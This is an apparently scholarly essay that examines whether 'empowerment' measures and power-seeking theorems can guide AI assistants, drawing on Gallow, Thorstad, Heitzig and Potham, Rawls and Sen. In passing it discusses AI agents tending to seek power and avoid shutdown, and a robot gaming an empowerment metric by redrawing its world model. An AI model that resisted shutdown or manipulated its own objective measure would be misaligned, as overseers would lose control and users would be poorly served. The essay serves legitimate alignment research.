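### How far random goals favour having options

Gallow imagines a superintelligent AI called Sia, whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. On average, every outcome satisfies her equally well, and each is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it. Knowing how much she likes one outcome doesn't help predict how much she likes any other.

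Gallow proves that in a one-off decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. The difference between their expected scores is a sum of independent quantities, each as likely to be positive as negative, so the sum is too. If an assistant has to choose between two actions with fixed consequences, and knows no more about a person's goals than Gallow assumes about Sia's, it has no reason to favor either action.

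This doesn't contradict Turner and colleagues, because the consequences of going to college aren't fixed. The student still has to choose between teaching and nursing. Each of those jobs beats the lighthouse half the time, but the better of the two beats it two-thirds of the time.

Gallow finds the same bias towards actions that leave more choices for later. In one example, a game offers Sia five prizes, one a day, and ends when she takes one. The first prize has a one-in-five chance of being her favourite, so the chance that she waits is four in five.

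He also finds that Sia will tend to keep her own desires and to favour actions that leave less to chance. The value of a nearly certain outcome varies more from one random goal to the next than the value of a mixture of outcomes, so it is more often either the best option or the worst. In an example with three actions, this makes their chances of being chosen about 38%, 33% and 29%.

Gallow thinks these biases are real but much weaker than the usual arguments require. An action can be more likely than others without being likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone picks either.

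A bias towards choices that *may* lead to more choices is also different from a bias towards safety. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. Other things being equal, her random desires will usually favour Russian roulette, because it opens up more possible plans and nothing in the sample of goals makes death worse than other outcomes. An assistant that chose for a person by counting which option most of these goals favour would choose Russian roulette.

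One of Gallow's objections carries less weight against the argument for empowering people. He says being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. An assistant could save him much of that time by doing the work for him.

The published replies mostly concern AI risk. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that an AI might want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, and they consider it unsettled exactly how strong the convergence arguments are. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid Gallow's criticism by deriving the direction of an AI system's incentive from premises about persistence, without using a goal distribution. But it concedes that a direction without a magnitude gives "an incentive, not a prediction". An assistant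 would have the same problem if it knew that an option had some value to a person, but not whether that value was worth what the person would have to give up.

### Whose goals are the rearranged ones?

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argued that the leading theorems face five challenges. His newer paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on the theorems of Turner and colleagues and raises three challenges to them.

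One objection is that the theorems don't show that AI agents would disempower humanity. In the theorems, an agent seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, which might be to drink green tea or save the whales. This objection applies to the warning about AI and doesn't weaken the case for empowering people.

The other two challenges do. Thorstad asks what would happen if designers replaced the dead end with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in freely but never leave. The states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most goals. Suppose it has 99 states and an agent can stay in any of them. With independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 99/100, compared with 2/3 for the right-hand room. By this measure, an assistant could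 apparently empower someone by confining them to a place where all they can do is choose among 99 harmless internal processes.

The natural reply is that all 99 would seem much the same to anyone, so they should get similar scores. If their scores are identical, Dreamland's POWER falls to 1/2, the same as the dead end's. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but observes that accepting it means giving up the kind of counting the theorem relied on. If a large network can be worth no more than a single state, we can't infer much about what an agent would want from the number of states.

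Thorstad's remaining challenge is that the existence of rearranged goals doesn't show that an agent is likely to have them. In the running example, an agent that scores the dead end 3, each place in the left-hand room 2 and each place in the right-hand room 1 will choose the dead end. It would go right if the dead end swapped scores with a place on the right, but it acts on the scores it has. Thorstad gives the example of someone who scores helping an old lady across the street 1 and robbing her −100. A person with those scores reversed would rob her, but it doesn't follow that the helpful person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more arrangements that favour crime, but hardly changes the chance that this person is a criminal.

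This seems the most serious of the three challenges for human empowerment, because an assistant serves one person and not their rearrangements.

A defender can answer that the assistant doesn't know which version it is dealing with. If it has no more reason to expect one arrangement than another, the four-to-two majority becomes a two-thirds probability, and choosing college is a sensible bet. But the theorem can't show that the assistant is this ignorant, because that depends on what it knows about people.

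Another defence is to count only goals we have some reason to expect. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) does this for AI systems by considering only the goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training. It assumes that the agent is equally likely to have learned any of these goals. Under some further assumptions, the agent is still likely to avoid being shut down in a new situation. This set of goals is better justified than the set of every possible rearrangement, which partly answers Thorstad. But the conclusion still depends on giving every goal in the set equal weight.

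### From a count to a recommendation

The theorems support claims about how many goals favour an action. To recommend college to a particular school leaver, an assistant would also need to know how likely that person is to have each goal and how much the choice matters for it.

Suppose school leavers who apply for the lighthouse job mostly want it, so the two arrangements that favour the lighthouse have a weight of 0.35 each and the other four have 0.075 each. College is still better in four of the six arrangements, but the chance that it is the better choice falls from 67% with equal weights to 30%. Its average value falls from 7.67 to 6.2, while the lighthouse's rises from 5.33 to 7.35.

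The count also leaves out how much a person gains or loses under each goal. Tarsney says he makes no quantitative claims about how much more likely an agent is to choose more power, apart from the result on interiority, because such claims would require precise assumptions about how goals are distributed.

This may not matter much for a warning about AI, since, as Tarsney remarks, a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about. But a 50/50 chance of helping someone is a poor reason to let an assistant close off something that person may want.

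## Which goals do measures of human power take for granted?

To calculate POWER, someone has to choose a goal distribution. Other measures of human power weight goals implicitly, even though their formulas contain only a person's actions and the states of the world, or a list of goals without weights. An assistant that uses one of these measures to rank situations is still judging which goals matter more, because any ranking treats some gains as bigger than others. Looking at what makes each measure go up reveals its implicit weights.

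### Counting outcomes

Channel-capacity empowerment treats a person's actions as the input to a communication channel and later states of the world as its output. Let A be the person's action and S the state that follows. The mutual information between them is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A),

where H(S) is the uncertainty about the state, in bits, before one knows the action, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. This depends on how often the person takes each action. Channel-capacity empowerment is the value of I(A; S) for whichever frequencies make it largest, so it describes what the person *could* do and ignores what they usually do.

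Suppose a person can press any of k buttons, and each reliably produces a different outcome. The button pressed determines the outcome, so H(S | A) = 0. H(S) reaches its maximum, log₂ k, when the k outcomes are equally likely. Eight buttons, for example, give three bits. A button that duplicates another's outcome adds nothing, and unreliable buttons give less. With two buttons that each produce the other's outcome 11% of the time, the person has half a bit instead of one.

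This formula contains no goal, but to get the full log₂ k bits, the person has to produce each outcome equally often, as they would if they were equally likely to want any of them. Each outcome adds one to k, whether it is a cup of tea, a phone call to a sister or a light blinking in an empty room.

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) constructed a case in which this goes badly wrong. A person has four possible goals and three steps to act. A robot can either give the person control over the goals while freezing a board of seven switches, or give the person control over the switches while blocking all four goals.

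With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step, since they can flip one of the seven or do nothing, so there are 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the goals, the person can reach one of four goals at one of three steps, or none at all, so there are only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised channel-capacity empowerment would therefore give the person the switches, and the person could not attain any of their goals. Adding more switches widens the gap without limit.

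People are indifferent to much of the world, just as they are to the switches, so the example is less contrived than it may seem. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out, people care whether a room is clean, not where each speck of dust lies, so any rich environment has far more states than a person has goals.

Which outcomes count as different also depends on what one records. Klyubin and colleagues showed this with an agent that moves on a grid and can push a box placed in the middle. If the outcome is just the agent's own position, every square gives the same empowerment. If the outcome also includes the box's position, the agent can do nothing new, but squares near the box give more empowerment because different routes to the same square can leave the box in different places.

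### Counting goals on a list

The measure that Heitzig and Potham propose avoids rewarding a robot for switches that nobody wants. It starts from a list of possible goals, each of which is a set of states in which the person would have what they want. For each goal g, the robot works out a capability C(g), which is how well the person would do at attaining g if they were pursuing it:

- If the person has already attained g, C(g) = 1.
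- If the episode has ended without g, C(g) = 0.
- Otherwise, C(g) is γ times its average value in the next state, where γ is the discount factor.

C is therefore the probability of attaining the goal, reduced for delay. If γ = 0.9 and the person has an 80% chance of attaining a goal in exactly two steps, and no chance at any other time, the goal has a capability of 0.8 × 0.9², or about 0.65.

The person's individual power is

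I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over the whole list and ζ, as in the menu example, favours goals that the person can attain reliably. With ζ = 2, someone who is sure of one goal and has a capability of 1/2 for each of two others has a sum of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, which is about 0.58 bits. Someone who can choose freely among k certain goals has log₂ k bits, just as with channel-capacity empowerment.

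This fixes the problem with the switchboard example. If the list contains only the person's four possible goals, the switches add nothing to the sum, and the robot does best by making those goals respond to the person.

Two of Heitzig and Potham's axioms concern the list of goals. Coverage requires every state to belong to at least one goal, so the person has always attained something, which keeps their power from falling below zero. Neutrality requires power to depend only on how many goals have each level of capability, not on which goals they are. Under this axiom, if a person's capability for seeing their children falls from 0.9 to 0.1 while their capability for owning a green umbrella rises from 0.1 to 0.9, their power stays the same.

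In practice, treating goals neutrally means giving them equal weights. The sum of C^ζ over the N goals on the list is N times its average, and N is the same in every situation, so ranking situations by individual power is the same as ranking them by that average. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues similarly show that one can read the formula as assuming a uniform prior over goals. A robot that uses this measure therefore ranks situations as if every goal on the list were equally likely, even if it has no beliefs about the person's goal.

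The person's measured power therefore depends heavily on which goals are on the list. Under another of the axioms, adding a goal raises their power if they can attain it and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose that, in the switchboard case, someone adds all 128 patterns of the seven switches to the list. Ignoring discounting, the person can produce 64 of them within three steps, counting the one they start with, so the switches now give log₂ 64 = 6 bits. Making the original goals respond gives only log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, for the four goals and the pattern already on the board, so the robot would go back to blocking everything the person might really want.

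Coverage doesn't prevent this. One can satisfy it with 128 separate goals or with a single goal that all 128 patterns fulfil.

### How the two measures are related

Heitzig and Potham compare their measure with channel-capacity empowerment for a single choice. If every outcome is its own goal, ζ = 1 and the person always picks the best action, individual power is at least as large as channel-capacity empowerment. With the two unreliable buttons, for example, the person has an 89% chance of getting whichever outcome they want, so their individual power is log₂(0.89 + 0.89), or about 0.83 bits. Their channel-capacity empowerment is 0.5 bits. For larger values of ζ, individual power is at least as large as a version of channel-capacity empowerment with a penalty for random outcomes. The inequality can fail when the person makes mistakes.

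Individual power and channel-capacity empowerment are fairly loosely connected. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared several measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states. Their results imply that these two measures put a pair of states in the same order only about four times out of five. Worthless outcomes can't explain the disagreement, because every outcome in these environments was a goal.

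### Averaging over rewards

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, offer what they believe is the first formal link between raising someone's empowerment and getting them more of what they want. The link concerns effective empowerment, the information that a person's actions carry about future states when the person behaves as they really do. Someone who could press either of two reliable buttons but always presses the left one has one bit of channel-capacity empowerment and no effective empowerment. Myers and colleagues add up this information over time and discount later steps.

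Their Theorem 3.1 can be written as

J ≥ (e / β) × √E.

Here E is effective empowerment, and J is the person's reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over a distribution of reward functions. The number e is about 2.718, and β measures how well the person chooses, as in the menu example. With β = 5, an effective empowerment of 0.25 guarantees an average reward of at least 0.27.

The proof assumes that people choose almost at random when they have little to gain from choosing well. Their actions then carry almost no information about what they want, which over a long horizon also limits how much information the actions can carry about where things will end up. So if someone's actions do carry a lot of information about the distant future, that person must have had something to gain from choosing well.

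The theorem needs four assumptions. The person must be noisily rational, meaning that they choose actions with better consequences more often. Every state must be reachable under some combination of human and robot behaviour. The horizon must be long enough, meaning that the discount factor is sufficiently close to 1. Finally, the rewards must follow a flat Dirichlet distribution, which favours no state in advance. This is like breaking a stick into as many pieces as there are states, with every combination of lengths equally likely, and giving each state a reward that depends on the length of its piece.

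Effective empowerment measures power against a distribution of goals that gives every state equal weight. Myers and colleagues note that the argument also works for other distributions, but generally needs a correction term favouring the states people are more likely to want. Plain effective empowerment leaves this term out. Its guarantee therefore suits a population whose goals are spread evenly over every state in the model, including states that differ only in where the dust lies.

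Noisy rationality also matters more than it may seem. In another example from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has two possible goals and a 90% chance of attaining whichever one they pursue. Someone then swaps what the two controls do. If the person keeps using the controls as before, their actions still carry 0.9 bits of information about the outcome, but their chance of getting what they want falls from 90% to zero. A noisily rational person would tend to switch to the other control. The theorem doesn't cover someone who hasn't noticed the change.

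Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the average. With β = 5, raising effective empowerment from 0.09 to 0.25 raises that bound from 0.16 to 0.27, but the true average could still fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

The theorem also doesn't show how any one person will do. An average reward of 0.27 could mean 0.3 for nine-tenths of the possible reward functions and 0 for the rest, and the theorem doesn't identify which group a given person's reward function belongs to. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that maximising empowerment may conflict with what someone wants. Their example is a family that decides to have a child, which will leave them far fewer choices of where to go on holiday. The researchers don't want an assistant to stand in the way of that decision.

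### Splitting a home into rooms

Equal weights are more of a problem because people can usually divide the same situation into outcomes, goals or states in more or less detail, and the measures change with the division.

Suppose an assistant can either arrange for someone to stay at home for the summer or get them a ticket to whichever of five cities they choose. They must use the ticket. Each choice has a certain outcome, so channel-capacity empowerment and individual power both equal log₂ of the number of outcomes the person can choose among.

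| How the model divides the world | Stay at home | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| "Home" and "away" | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Home and each city | 0 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Each of ten rooms at home and each city | 3.32 bits | 2.32 bits |
| Each room and each of twenty districts per city | 3.32 bits | 6.64 bits |

Travel gives more power in the second row and less in the third. The person, the cities and the home's ten rooms stay the same. The only difference is that someone wrote "kitchen", "hall" and so on instead of "home".

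The distribution in the theorem about effective empowerment has the same problem. With six states, the chance that the highest reward falls on "home" is one in six. If home is instead described as ten rooms, alongside the same five cities, the chance that it falls somewhere at home is two in three. A flat distribution over the detailed description is therefore far from flat over the simple one, and no distribution is flat over every description. The ranking by POWER with independent uniform rewards also reverses, since staying at home rises from 1/2 to 10/11 while travel stays at 5/6.

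Splitting every item in a model into d parts adds log₂ d bits to both options, so detail added evenly doesn't change the difference between them. But a model of the world is unlikely to be equally detailed everywhere. A household robot will probably have a detailed map of the kitchen and little more than a name for Lisbon. That would give it a reason to keep people at home, because it would count more possible outcomes there.

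Individual power has some protection against this. If "at home" remains a single goal on the list, dividing the home into rooms makes no difference, because being in any room attains it. Someone could therefore improve the robot's map without changing anyone's measured power. Channel-capacity empowerment has no separate list of goals, so the only way to get this protection is to decide which outcomes to treat as the same.

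### Can a good world model supply the right level of detail?

A defender of these measures can reply that nobody would choose a description at random. A good model of the world groups things by whether they behave alike, and perhaps an assistant needs no other guidance in choosing a description.

For living things, the right level of detail might be what they can perceive. *Empowerment* measures what an agent can both influence and sense, and *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes what happens when each sensor carries a penalty. Some sensors reliably disappear, while others remain because they provide enough empowerment to outweigh the penalty. On this view, an animal's senses already reflect which differences matter in the niche where it evolved. Similarly, an assistant could count two outcomes as different only if the person could tell them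 apart.

This would remove the specks of dust but not the switches, which anyone can see. People can distinguish thousands of shades of paint without caring which one is on a car park wall. They also care about things they can't perceive, such as whether a friend abroad is safe. The differences people can perceive are therefore only a rough guide to what they care about.

In a continuous world, noise often determines how finely outcomes are distinguished. A person who could set a dial to any position with perfect precision would have infinitely many outcomes to choose from, and so infinitely many bits of power. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) avoids this by adding noise to the agent's observations, which blurs nearby outcomes together. If a slider is a metre long and the blur is about a centimetre, the slider has roughly 100 distinguishable positions,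 or 6.6 bits. With a ten-centimetre blur it has roughly ten, or 3.3 bits. The method also uses a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count. Real instruments have noise of their own, but when an assistant compares a slider with a choice of careers, somebody has to decide how much blur each gets.

Distinguishing outcomes in too much detail makes empowerment useless in a different way. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — an Introduction*, imagine an agent that can sense every action it has ever taken. Every sequence of actions then leads to a different outcome, so every situation gives the same empowerment and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" and describe how to choose an appropriate resolution as an open research question.

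The approach works well when a world is already divided into equal pieces. In a 2025 experiment, Heitzig and Potham put a robot in a small grid where a locked door separated a person from a green square the person wanted to reach. The robot did not know about the green square and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. But, as in the simulation by Du and colleagues, the person's goal was one of the squares, so the grid already determined how finely to divide the world.

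For more complicated worlds, Heitzig and Potham advised against making each final state a separate goal, partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". They suggested sorting the final states into non-overlapping groups and making each group a goal. This prevents double counting, but it doesn't determine which groups to use. Each row of the table about the summer is one such grouping.

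In their 2026 paper, Heitzig and Potham consider the opposite danger, that whoever draws up a separate list of goals may get it wrong or manipulate it, for instance by including many variants of some goals and few of others. They therefore discuss deriving the list from the world model, which in the simplest case makes every state a goal. That leaves no separate list to manipulate, but the result again depends on how finely the model divides the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add that a robot maximising individual power can manipulate the choice of goals. In the summer example, it could raise the person's measured power by more than three bits just by redrawing its map of the home.

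Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this weakness. When they ask others to look for faults in their approach, they name the model's level of granularity and the choice of potential goals. They warn that mistakes in either could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models and so to "wishful thinking".

Their most promising suggestion is to derive the list from what language models have learned about the goals people generally have. The list would probably include seeing one's children and leave out most patterns of switches. The robot could still ignore which of these goals a particular person has, but the list itself would contain a judgement about what people want. A neutral robot would also give every goal on the list the same weight, so finding a parking space would count as much as seeing one's children.

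## Are human goals like goals drawn at random?

The first main objection to the argument for empowerment is that human goals differ in regular ways from an even spread over all possible goals. An assistant that gives every possible goal the same weight may therefore favor an option that serves most of those goals but suits hardly any real person. Equal weighting would do no harm if human goals were close to an even spread.

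### Four departures from an even spread

Human goals cluster on a few outcomes. Suppose a museum can load its audio guide with either five widely spoken languages or thirty rare ones. The thirty give each visitor 4.9 bits of channel-capacity empowerment, and the five give only 2.3. If a visitor were equally likely to want any of the 35 languages, the thirty would also be the better choice, because they would include the visitor's language 86% of the time. But if 95% of visitors want one of the five, a museum that assumes an even spread and loads the thirty will fail to serve at least 95% of its visitors.

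People also often want to keep something as it is, such as a friendship or the house where they raised their children. If goals were drawn evenly at random, such goals would be very rare. If someone could live in any of 100 places, and each is equally likely to be their favourite, there is a 1% chance that they already live in it. A helper who assumed this would expect almost everyone to gain from moving. Many people do want to move, but far fewer than 99%, because people tend to choose where they live and grow attached to it afterwards.

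Some goals are about how something happens or who does it. A climber who wants to reach the summit on foot gets nothing from a cable car, and a father may want to be the one who teaches his daughter to read. One reader who otherwise agreed with Cannell's essay made a similar point about power, writing that barely winning a very hard video game feels far better than winning with a free power-up that makes the player invincible.

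A reward function that scores only where the climber ends up can't express the goal of reaching the summit on foot. Treating "at the summit, on foot" and "at the summit, by cable car" as separate states fixes this. But if the model records ten yes-or-no facts about the journey, the summit becomes 1,024 states. A goal drawn at random, with all those states treated alike, is no more likely to depend on whether the climber walked than on a trivial fact such as whether they sneezed.

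The fourth departure is that people can attain some goals only by closing off options. Another reader of the essay gave the examples of tourists who go deep into the ocean in a submarine and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The same reader pointed to an experiment in which Du and colleagues gave people an automatic copilot for a spacecraft-landing game. When the researchers put too much weight on the pilot's empowerment, the copilot tended to override the pilot and hover, since a craft can go in many more directions from the air than after it has landed.

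Myers and colleagues describe a family who have a child and so have fewer places to go on holiday. Even if having a child is on the list of goals, a family's measured power can still fall when they have one. Suppose a couple's list contains that goal and ten holiday destinations, all of which they can attain for certain, but they could manage only three of the destinations with a baby. By Heitzig and Potham's measure of individual power, ignoring delay, they have log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits, before the birth. Afterwards they have attained one goal and can attain three others, which gives log₂ 4, or 2 bits.

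Giving the child more weight doesn't help. If having a child counts as much as w destinations, the sum inside the logarithm falls from w + 10 to w + 3 when the couple has one, however large w is, because being *able* to have a child already counts as much as having one. An assistant that maximised this number would have the couple put off the child for as long as the option lasted.

Adding enough goals that only parents can attain, such as taking a daughter to her first day at school, would reverse the result. But the result would again depend on how someone drew up the list.

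### Rawls and the goods that everyone wants

Political philosophers had a very similar argument in the 1970s. John Rawls wanted to compare citizens' situations without judging their ways of life, so in *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999) he used a list of "primary goods", which are rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and a sense of one's own worth. He supposed that a rational person wants these "whatever else he wants", because having more of them generally helps people carry out their plans. In his theory, a just society shares these goods fairly and doesn't look into what people do with them.

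This is close to Goal Realization, the claim that power helps agents with many different goals, but it is about people. Adina Schwartz, in *Moral neutrality and primary goods* (1973), and Thomas Nagel, in *Rawls on Justice* (1973), raised the same objection to it, that primary goods serve some conceptions of the good better than others. Schwartz's example was a socialist who believes the good life lies in fulfilling work and doesn't think more wealth would improve it. Nagel observed that primary goods are less useful to people who think a good life is possible only in a particular kind of society, such as one that works together to develop higher human capacities. Such people can't buy the society they need with their own share of the money.

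Rawls could answer that nobody has to accept more than they want. This is the argument about nested options again. It works well for a monk, who can turn down a pay rise, but not for the person Nagel describes, who lacks the kind of society they want and can't get it by turning down money.

Rawls gave a fuller answer in *Social unity and primary goods*, an essay in Sen and Williams's collection *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He wrote that the list of primary goods depends on a conception of citizens as people with two overriding interests, which are to develop and act on a sense of justice and to form, revise and pursue their own view of what is good. He rejected basing the list on a survey of people's final ends and what helps with them, since people may share few final ends, if any. Rawls admitted that his book had been ambiguous about this. He also denied that a society should help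 people with every possible goal, because some people want to oppress others.

Rawls defended primary goods by claiming only that they help with a wide enough range of worthwhile goals. He did not claim that they help equally with all goals, or with most of the goals one could list. He based his claim partly on general facts about what human beings want and need. An argument for empowerment could make the same kind of claim, but it would no longer be neutral about goals.

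The essay also discusses expensive tastes. The same income better satisfies someone content with milk, bread and beans than someone who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Rawls replied that people are partly responsible for their tastes, and that it would be unfair to give less to those with modest tastes to spare others the results of their lack of foresight.

This may be a good answer about fairness, but it is not much use to an assistant with one user. The assistant isn't dividing anything among citizens, and it would be odd for it to tell the user to learn to like beans. Rawls proposed primary goods only for judging a society's basic institutions, and said it was "another matter entirely" whether they suited other comparisons.

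### What people can do with the same goods

The economist Amartya Sen made a different objection in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?*. He argued that people differ in what they can do with primary goods. Someone who uses a wheelchair and someone who doesn't may have the same income and the same right to travel, but if every bus has steps, only one of them can take the bus to work. Needs also vary with climate, working conditions and body size. Sen thought Rawls was partly guilty of "fetishism" because he treated the goods themselves as the advantage and left out what they did for people.

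Sen proposed looking at "basic capabilities", such as being able to move about, eat properly, have clothing and shelter, and take part in community life. Rawls had set special health needs aside by assuming everyone fell within a normal range. In the 1982 essay, he accepted that Sen's idea might be an essential complement to primary goods for those needs.

Sen also gives a reason not to rely on what people seem to want. He imagines a disabled man who is as happy as anyone else because he is cheerful by nature or has learned to expect little. His happiness doesn't show that he needs no help. An assistant that had learned his goals by watching him might never suggest a ramp, since he had long ago stopped trying to go out, while one that tried to increase his power would at least consider it. This is a strong point in favour of empowerment, and it depends on human goals being unlike random ones,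 in that people fit their goals to what they can get.

The fetishism objection mostly doesn't apply to measures of power, because they are based on what a particular person can bring about and count money only for what it lets that person do. The objection would apply to an assistant that simply gave everyone the same amount of money.

But Sen also warned that any index of capabilities needs weights, and that the weights depend partly on a society's conventions about what matters. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom rules out such weights.

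### Freedom for unknown purposes

Ian Carter's *A Measure of Freedom* (1999) defends freedom without assuming any particular spread of goals. Michael Garnett describes the distinction behind this defence. The *specific* value of a freedom is the value of being free to do a particular thing, such as practise a religion or cross the street. Its *non-specific* value is the value it has simply as freedom.

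Carter argues that freedom has non-specific value partly because people are ignorant. They can't foresee everything they will learn or come to want, so they can't list the freedoms that will turn out to be useful. So it makes sense for them to want freedom in general, as well as the freedoms they can already see a use for. Someone who packs spare cash for a long trip reasons this way. Unlike Kreps's theory of menus, Carter's argument also covers uses that nobody has thought of yet.

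Charles Taylor had already objected to measuring freedom by quantity in *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* (1979). He compared Britain with communist Albania, which had abolished religion but had very few traffic lights. Londoners have to stop at lights several times a day, while a ban on worship affects something many people do once a week or not at all. If we counted only restricted acts, Albania could count as freer. Taylor found this absurd, because freedom of worship matters far more than freedom to drive through a junction.

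A defender of Carter can reply that a ban on religion blocks much more than a weekly service, including everything that believers would have built, published and organised. That may well be enough to make Albania come out less free than Britain, but only because it adds more acts to the count. With enough traffic lights in Britain, Albania would come out freer again. One can also agree with Carter that freedom in general is worth having and still think that how much freedom someone has depends on the importance of what they can do.

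Ignorance about the future is also a matter of degree. A fifteen-year-old girl may have no idea whether she will want to be a vet or a violinist, but she can be confident that she won't want chronic pain. Carter's argument gives her a good reason to keep some options she can't yet see a use for, but no way to work out how much of what she already cares about to give up for them.

### Do people want control for its own sake?

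If people want control as a final goal, giving them more of it serves them directly, and convergence hardly matters. Economists have tested this.

In *The Control Premium* (2014), Owens, Grossman and Fackler had participants bet either on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. They also asked participants how likely each of the two was to be right, to find out which bet each participant thought had better odds. If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of decisions, but they did so in 64.9%. On average, they were willing to give up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings to keep control.

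So people seem to value control for its own sake, but to give up only a limited amount for it. If these figures carried over to other choices, an assistant could reasonably keep someone in charge when this made them do 10% worse by their other goals, but not 50% worse. The figures may not carry over, since betting on oneself in a quiz is also a matter of pride. And control in this experiment meant deciding the result oneself, which is different from having many options.

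In *Keeping Doors Open* (2004), Shin and Ariely had participants play a computer game with three doors, behind which they could click to earn money. In one version, a door shrank while the player was elsewhere and eventually vanished unless the player went back to it. Players spent effort and money to keep these options open even when the rooms seemed to be of little interest. They continued after gaining experience and after the researchers had told them about the payoffs. In *Predictably Irrational* (2008), Ariely reports that players in this version earned about 15% less than those whose doors did not vanish.

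The last of Shin and Ariely's experiments suggests that the players kept doors open more because they disliked losing them than because they wanted flexibility. An assistant that kept the doors open without using the players' clicks would have helped them, mostly by letting them stop worrying about the doors. If it had used their clicks, it would have repeated their mistake.

### Will goals even out over time?

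Cannell has a defence that doesn't depend on what people want now. He points out that human values drift, so any error in modelling them compounds over time. He argues that an AI that handled this uncertainty correctly would arrive at a "max entropy" distribution over future goals, the most spread-out distribution that fits what it knows. He says that for a wide class of goals, maximising empowerment is equivalent to maximising the average over that distribution.

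Uncertainty about one person's goal probably does grow in this way, but the possible goals need not end up equally likely. Suppose someone's main goal today is to live near their family, and three other main goals are possible. They live for a very long time, and each decade there is a 20% chance that they replace their main goal with one drawn at random from the four, which may be the same goal again. The table gives the chance that they want to live near their family, first if all four goals are equally likely in each draw, and then if 70% of draws produce that goal because it is common among people.

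| Decades from now | Draws are even | Draws follow a human pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 85% | 94% |
| 5 | 50% | 80% |
| 10 | 33% | 73% |
| 20 | 26% | 70% |

In both cases, the AI's knowledge of this particular person gradually becomes useless, but in the second case its knowledge of people in general remains useful. This kind of drift leads to an even spread of people across goals only if, when all goals have equally many followers, each would gain as many as it lost. Human goals seem unlikely to behave like that, since far more people come to love their children than come to love patterns of switches.

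Cannell also expects competition for resources to favour values related to empowerment among future people, who may by then be uploads (human minds that run on computers). Their goals would then cluster around power instead of being evenly spread. An AI that had spent centuries increasing people's power would suit these successors very well, but only because they had come to want power.

Byrnes (2022), in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, argues that this would be a disaster. He separates people's final goals, such as truth, beauty, friendship, love and fun, from the power they would use to attain them, and calls the final goals "the whole value of the future". Friendship may have evolved because friends are useful, so today it goes along with power fairly well. But an AI that was extremely good at maximising power would find the cases where friendship and power don't go together.

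Byrnes imagines an AI setting up a system of contracts that manages cooperation better than trust and friendship do. The AI then removes those feelings from people, who no longer need them. These people might have more power than before, but Byrnes would still consider the change a terrible loss. He wants trust and friendship to survive into the distant future.

In replies that Byrnes printed alongside his own text, Cannell says that a successful AI would probably not do this. It would also have a learned model of what people want in the short term and a conservative idea of the "humanity" it was meant to empower, and its designers would have some control over how it weighed the near future against the far one. These precautions are sensible, but the first two put information about human beings back into the system, so they defend a mixture of empowerment and value learning.

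Byrnes's objection is stronger if the AI can influence what people want. Without that influence, giving people resources and letting their values develop is a reasonable response to not knowing what they will come to value. But if the AI does have influence, uncertainty about people's future goals is a poor reason to be indifferent to them. Parents don't know what their children will value at forty, but most still care a great deal whether those values include other people.

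### How much convergence is left?

Human goals depart from an even spread in ways that sometimes strengthen the case for power. Under almost all human goals, death is worse than most other outcomes, unlike under the random goals that led Gallow's Sia to choose Russian roulette. People therefore converge on staying alive much more strongly than agents with random goals would.

The same goes for health, knowledge and safety from ruin. The woman who wants to stay in her house, the climber, the father teaching his daughter to read and the couple with a new baby have very different goals, and three of them want things that an even spread of goals makes rare or can't express. All of them do better if they are well, know what is going on and can pay their bills. Most of Sen's basic capabilities are useful in the same way.

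There are still exceptions. A hunger striker gives up health on purpose, and many people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and incurable illness, choose not to be tested. If they took the test, they could still act as if they had never learned the result, as in Tarsney's argument about free information, but that wouldn't protect their peace of mind. An assistant can allow for many such cases by offering information and treatment without pressing them on anyone.

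Convergence is much weaker for wealth beyond a comfortable income, and for status, influence and a wider choice of places to live. These usually take time or attention, and people disagree about whether they are worth it. A promotion may use up the evenings that the father had set aside for reading lessons. The four departures also do the most harm here, because an assistant that assumes an even spread of goals will overrate change and new options and underrate what the person already has.

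The boundary between the two groups isn't sharp, and the standard measures of power put it in the wrong place. Suppose a couple can choose among three holiday destinations, and an assistant can either add a fourth or install a smoke alarm that removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying in a fire before they go. The fourth destination adds about 0.4 bits to their channel-capacity empowerment, while the alarm adds less than 0.002 bits. Most people would rather have the alarm, but an assistant that only counted outcomes would add the destination.

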